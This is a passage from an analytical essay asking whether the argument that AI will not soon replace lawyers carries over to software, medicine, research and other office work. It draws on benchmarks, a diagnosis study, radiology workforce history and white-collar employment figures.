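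Nobody yet has good evidence that junior lawyers are learning less. Quinn Emanuel's juniors, who now check AI's drafts, may learn by correcting them. They may also miss what they would have learned by getting stuck, such as why a promising argument fails. In the Minnesota trial, students who had used AI to gather sources wrote better analyses afterwards without it. This is mildly encouraging, but it was only one exercise, and a lawyer's training takes years.

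The old way of training may also have been worse than lawyers remember. In Goodman-Delahunty and colleagues' study, more experienced lawyers were no better at predicting how their own cases would end. Months of sorting documents probably taught juniors little about judges or clients. A firm could use the time AI saves to bring juniors into interviews, negotiations and hearings, or to give them practice cases with detailed feedback, much as Harvey does for its models. Clients won't pay for that, so someone else would have to, and it would take up partners' time.

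Roberts and Wilkins expect the lawyers who remain to move into work that needs more judgement and into fields such as strategy and regulation, where legal problems mix with others. They concede that this might be "what every disrupted profession tells itself", and that accounting firms, companies' own lawyers and new AI-based firms already compete for this work. They support their prediction with arguments and examples rather than measurements.

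If AI halved the number of lawyers, about half as many recruits a year could keep the profession staffed, so a fall in graduate hiring wouldn't by itself cause a shortage. A shortage would develop if hiring fell faster than the need for experienced lawyers, but it would take years to notice. A firm that stops taking graduates in 2026 won't be short of lawyers with eight years' experience until 2034. Susskind expects most AI systems to need no human supervision by then, in which case clients may not need those lawyers. But if Lord Sales is right that an expert cadre will still have to oversee AI, many of those experts will have to come from the graduates firms are deciding whether to hire now.

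## Whether the argument carries over to other professions

The objection can be extended to other professions on the grounds that they resemble law. AI's skill with their documents would then also be weak evidence about their future. How far this is true depends on four features of the work.

Whether the argument carries over to another profession depends most on how easily someone can check the results. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task half the time, and a quick test reveals which attempts worked. Five independent attempts then give a 97% chance of at least one success. Without the test, the user can't tell which of the five answers to use. In practice, extra attempts help less than this, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly.

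Quick feedback matters because developers can train a model on it, as they did in mathematics. A licence requirement keeps a qualified person involved however good the model gets. The more damage an error can do, the more checking is worth paying for.

| | Cheap to check? | Feedback | Licence | Cost of an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law | Citations, yes; strategy, no | Months or years | Usually, to represent others | The client's case |
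| Software | Often, by running tests; design is harder | Seconds to days | No | Often small, because programmers can undo a change; large in a bank or an aircraft |
| Medicine | Sometimes, with another test | Minutes to years | Yes | A patient's health or life |
| Research | Proofs, yes; choice of topic, no | Days to years | No | Mostly wasted time and money |

### Software

Software should be the hardest case for the objection, because programmers can test a change within seconds and don't need a license to work. Epoch AI, a research group, found that AI progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. It cautioned that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to verify.

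The best-known measure of this progress comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. METR times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, then gives the same tasks to AI agents. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that the model should complete half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, reported on 20 November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, a rate that would increase them about tenfold in a year. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

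Even forecasters who know this field well have been surprised. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) revisited her January guess that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March, she thought her software forecasts were much too cautious. Claude Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours, compared with about five for a model released two and a half months earlier. The 12-hour estimate was very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

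Two reanalyses suggest that METR's trend is more trustworthy than any single horizon. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but plausible errors in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) examined 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people from two to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

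METR's graph is based on software and research tasks, so it can't show by itself that AI will soon replace much of the world's office staff, although people often post it as evidence of that, as Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) lists the reliance on these tasks as an important limitation, because AI's abilities vary greatly between kinds of work.

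Even in software, code that passes its tests may not be good code. FrontierCode, a test from Cognition, measures whether a project's maintainers would accept an AI agent's change to it. In version 1.1, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, each agent works alone on a real issue from an open-source project. Graders then use hidden tests and a maintainer's rubric that also covers style and the project's conventions.

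Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard in October. More than 20 experienced developers each spent over 40 hours per task, and the model solutions change 89% more lines of code than before. Some criteria check for things the instructions leave out. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the program and a similar part has the same bug, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5's score fell from 54.6% on version 1.1 to 45.5% on version 2.0, and Gemini 4 Argon's fell from 47.5% to 26.3%. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2.

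Claude Fable 5.2's score of 49.1% is an average in which a change that breaks an essential requirement scores zero, and any other change earns up to 100% depending on how many further criteria it meets. At least 49.1% of its changes, and probably more, must therefore have met every essential requirement, so the score doesn't mean that maintainers would reject half of them. Cognition sells a coding agent, Devin, and the low scores support its view that software engineering is "far from solved". But agents do miss real requirements, such as reusing code the project already has, and these resemble the unwritten expectations a partner has of a junior lawyer.

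Evidence on programmers' jobs is mixed. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found in payroll records that employment of US software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen nearly 20% from its late-2022 peak by July 2025. Employment of older developers held up much better. Amodei predicts this pattern, but higher interest rates and heavy pandemic hiring may explain part of it.

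The Bureau of Labor Statistics projects 15% more jobs for software developers and testers from 2024 to 2034, but 6% fewer for computer programmers, a smaller group that mostly turns other people's designs into code. So the bureau expects the job that consists mainly of coding to shrink while the one that combines coding with other work grows. These figures predate the models of late 2026, but they are still a reason not to assume that the profession most open to automation will shrink first.

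### Medicine

The strongest recent evidence in medicine favours AI on a kind of work that legal tests mostly omit, even though medicine ought to resemble law because doctors need a licence and their mistakes can kill.

In October 2026 Microsoft published a study of MAI-DxO in *Science*. The system uses several AI "doctors" that propose diagnoses, debate them and choose the next step. Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026) announced the results. The AI and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases, asking questions and ordering tests before making a diagnosis.

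| Share of correct diagnoses | AI | Physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* | 83% | 36% with reference materials |
| More typical emergency cases | 80% | 47% |

Park (2026), writing for the Korean news site iNews24, adds that there were 304 hard cases and that physicians without reference materials got 22% right. Revell (2026), in *Microsoft says its AI tool outperforms generalist doctors in complex diagnoses*, reported that the system was more than twice as accurate as the doctors on complex cases. It was 1.7 times as accurate on the emergency cases.

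The study weakens one argument against AI in the professions, that models do poorly when they have to gather the facts themselves. Legal benchmarks usually start from a prepared question. In *DLawBench*, models had to interview the client, and even the best one left out many necessary questions. MAI-DxO also had to decide what to ask, as well as which medical tests to order, and it still won while keeping costs down by avoiding unnecessary tests.

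But the physicians weren't the people who would normally handle the hardest cases. Park reports the technology site TechCrunch's objection that hospitals send such cases to specialists or teams. A fair test of replacement would compare the system with those specialists or teams.

The simulation also removed much of what makes working with patients difficult. A simulated patient doesn't forget a symptom because it seems irrelevant, as Novak forgot her voicemail. Nobody has to examine an abdomen, persuade a frightened person to accept a scan or notice that someone has stopped taking their tablets. The study didn't establish whether patients would do better, according to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). Microsoft and a Boston hospital, Beth Israel Deaconess, have begun to study real patients.

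Journal cases also involve a diagnosis worth publishing, which most people with a headache don't have. Suppose one patient in 1,000 has a rare disease, and an AI system detects it 95% of the time but wrongly suspects it in 2% of everyone else. Among 1,000 patients, it would raise about 20 false alarms for each real case. A test of hard cases can't measure how common such false alarms would be in ordinary practice, though the emergency cases should come closer to it.

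The harm that errors cause can also favour AI. If AI prevented mistakes, as Microsoft's results suggest it might, a hospital would have reason to use it even if it saved no time. High stakes slow the adoption of an unproven system, but they become a reason to adopt it once it has proved better than people.

### The forecast about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist whose research underlies modern AI, made a similar forecast about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images. He told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He thought it obvious that AI would read the images better within five years, though he said it might take ten.

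The ten years have now passed, and radiologists are in demand. The Harvey L. Neiman Health Policy Institute, a radiology research group, counted 37,482 radiologists enrolled to treat patients on Medicare, the US public insurance scheme, in 2023. It projected about 47,000 by 2055, even if the number of training places doesn't grow. The *New York Times* reported in May 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large US hospital group, employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Deena Mousa wrote in *Works in Progress* in 2025 that US programmes offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology that year.

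Mousa's explanation resembles the argument about lawyers. Radiologists spend only about a third of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as talking to patients and other doctors. Many AI tools could detect only a single condition and did worse on images from hospitals that hadn't supplied their training data. Regulators and insurers also made it hard to use a tool without a doctor. Meanwhile, faster and cheaper imaging led doctors to order more scans, so demand for radiologists rose along with their productivity. This illustrates the sixth premise more clearly than any example from law so far.

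Hinton told the *New York Times* that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. He may be right about the direction, because the tools that failed to replace radiologists were mostly narrow, and a general model that can read the scan, question the patient and write the report could take over more of the job at once. Radiology shows that a correct forecast about a task can lead to a badly wrong forecast about an occupation, but not that every such forecast will fail.

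### Research

Nobody needs a licence to do research, so a laboratory could already give a whole project to AI. AI companies have strong reasons to try this, and they publish figures on the results.

OpenAI's second report on the subject, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated that its agents completed without help 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the success rate rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). The mix of tasks also changed, so part of the gain may come from researchers learning what to delegate.

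In Udinmwen (2026), *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, agents' success depended heavily on the kind of work. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but failed 75% of the time at tasks that involved complex code for running finished models. Programmers can test that code, so a task that is easy to check evidently isn't always easy for agents to do.

These results also indicate how much easier METR's tasks are than everyday work. OpenAI's agents succeed about half the time at jobs of roughly three hours, one-ninth of the 27 hours METR measured. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) reports a similar comparison at an 80% success rate, where horizons extrapolated from METR's results were 33 times as long as OpenAI's own figures implied and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being messier than a benchmark.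 Some of it probably comes from how each organisation measures human time, since the people in METR's original tests were usually new to the code, while OpenAI's researchers already know the code they work on. A 33-fold gap would close in about 18 months if real-world horizons doubled every 3.6 months, but Naam finds that they are growing more slowly.

On average, each OpenAI researcher now runs agents for the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour workdays a day. That doesn't mean each researcher has replaced five or six colleagues. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* explained that an earlier figure, 3.1, measured how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they can replace. In September, Fortune reported that more than half of the successful tasks lasting four to eight hours had needed a person to step in at least once. OpenAI's first *Research acceleration* report (2026),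 from the same month, described people setting priorities, judging ideas and deciding which systems to release.

The researchers disagree about how long this will last. The Rundown AI reports that some complained about agents' judgement and about "AI slop". They said people came up with a sample of the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but that OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce key insights for its successor. One had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents. Colleagues willing to make that trade could shrink a team long before AI could do all its work.

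*TASTE* (2026), by Baig, Joren and Benton, tries to measure the ability to judge ideas. They gave AI models 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. In August the best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Guessing would give 50%, and with only 92 pairs luck can easily move a score by ten points, so the best model may have done little better than guessing.

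In November, Sarah Wang repeated the test with newer models. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. The test is too small to show that models got worse. They had improved a good deal at checkable work in those three months, but the test showed none of that improvement. The experts' labels also don't prove quality, since an expert can prefer a proposal that would have produced nothing useful.

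METR found something similar with a different method. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues found, however, that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so the weakness may be temporary. For now, the evidence from research work supports the objection's third premise better than the evidence from legal work does, because someone has at least measured the judgement in question.

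### Three tests across occupations

Three well-known tests cover a wider range of office work, and they seem to disagree wildly about how much of it AI can do.

| Test | The work | What counts as success | Best score at launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval (OpenAI, September 2025) | 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, about seven hours each | An expert, comparing blind, rates AI's work as good as a professional's or better | Just under 50%, Claude Opus 4.1 |
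| Remote Labor Index (Scale AI and the Center for AI Safety, October 2025) | 240 freelance projects, about 29 hours each on average | Evaluators think a reasonable client would accept AI's work as at least equal to the freelancer's | 2.5%, Manus |
| APEX-Agents (Mercor, January 2026) | 480 tasks in banking, consulting and corporate law | The work meets every criterion in a rubric | 24.0%, Gemini 3 Flash |

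Scores on GDPval and APEX-Agents rose quickly. OpenAI reported 83% on GDPval for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, and Google reported 33.5% on APEX-Agents for Gemini 3.1 Pro in February. On the Remote Labor Index, Claude Opus 4.5 had reached 3.75% by around the end of 2025. Much stronger models have appeared since, so these figures don't show what AI can do now. But because they date from about the same period, comparing them can show how much a test's design affects its score.

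Differences between models can't explain the gap, because the same model scores much higher on one benchmark than on another. GPT-5 matched or beat professionals on about 40% of GDPval's tasks but completed only 1.7% of the freelance projects. GPT-5.2 scored 70.9% on GDPval and about 23% on APEX-Agents.

The kind of work explains much of the difference in results. GDPval's tasks mostly end in a document, spreadsheet or set of slides, and the agent receives clear instructions and the files it needs. The freelance projects include animation, architecture and video games, which require specialised software and trained visual judgement. On these projects, agents often submitted incomplete or poor-quality work, and sometimes files that wouldn't open. A low score on them is weak evidence of how agents would do at a lawyer's work, which is nearly all text.

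A project's length also matters, because the chances of completing each part multiply, as they do across the criteria in Harvey's benchmark. An agent with a 48% chance of completing each of five independent parts would complete the whole project 2.5% of the time. The best launch score on the Remote Labor Index was also 2.5%. The match is a coincidence, but the calculation shows how one level of ability can produce both headline figures.

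The benchmarks also define success differently. In GDPval's comparisons, AI can win with flawed work if the professional's is worse. On APEX-Agents, as on Harvey's benchmark, work fails if it misses a single criterion. The agent must also search a large collection of files for what it needs. GDPval is therefore more useful to a firm that will review AI's drafts than to a client who wants to do without the professional. Even a high GDPval score can't show how often AI finishes a job, because each task ends when the agent hands in its work.

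### White-collar hiring

If AI were already replacing office workers in large numbers, employment figures should show a decline. They do, though the cause is unclear. Axios' *1m+ missing jobs* (2026), published in November, describes a report by two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US. White-collar employment in the US has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy added 4.4 million jobs. White-collar employment is now 1.5 million jobs below its pre-pandemic trend. The gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, which is how Axios expected AI's effect to appear when it interviewed Amodei.

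The report names AI only as a possible cause. The decline began a month after GPT-4's release, when AI could complete very little office work without help, so higher interest rates and overstaffing after the pandemic probably started it. AI may since have given employers a reason not to resume hiring. The figure of 1.5 million also depends on the assumption that the old trend would have continued.

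Companies blame AI for relatively few layoffs. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 such layoffs between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off well over a million people in an ordinary month. Unemployment was 4.0% in November, according to HRD America, far below the 10–20% that Amodei warned of. Hiring had stalled, however, and a graduate who can't find a first job could reasonably call that a crisis. Legal employment reached a record in October, so law isn't leading a decline in jobs.

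### Where the legal argument applies

The argument about lawyers applies best to medicine and other licensed work where errors are serious and slow to appear. A structural engineer, for example, takes responsibility for a design that may not face its worst storm for thirty years. As in law, a licence requirement wouldn't protect junior posts.

The argument carries over only in part to research. Research also depends on judgement that is hard to check, but no law requires a human researcher, and a bad experiment usually wastes only time and money. If models learn to choose good projects, researchers will have little else to protect their jobs, whereas lawyers would still be needed to sign briefs even if AI matched their judgement.

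Most of the argument does not carry over to software. Tests catch many errors, developers can train models on the test results, and nobody has to sign the code. It is still true that writing code is only part of a programmer's job, and that people may want much more software if it gets cheaper. Together these points may be enough to keep programmers employed, but they don't make AI's ability to write good code weak evidence about programmers' future.

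The argument is weakest in work where the document is nearly all the client wants. A shopkeeper who needs a poster can see at once whether she likes it, may use any designer or none, and loses little if it turns out badly. According to Fortune, Goldman sees AI weighing on jobs in marketing, graphic design and customer service, which is where we would expect trouble first from these features. Some legal work is similar. A small business owed £500 can read a reminder letter, judge whether it is clear and send another if it fails. Garfield, an AI law firm, already sells such letters.
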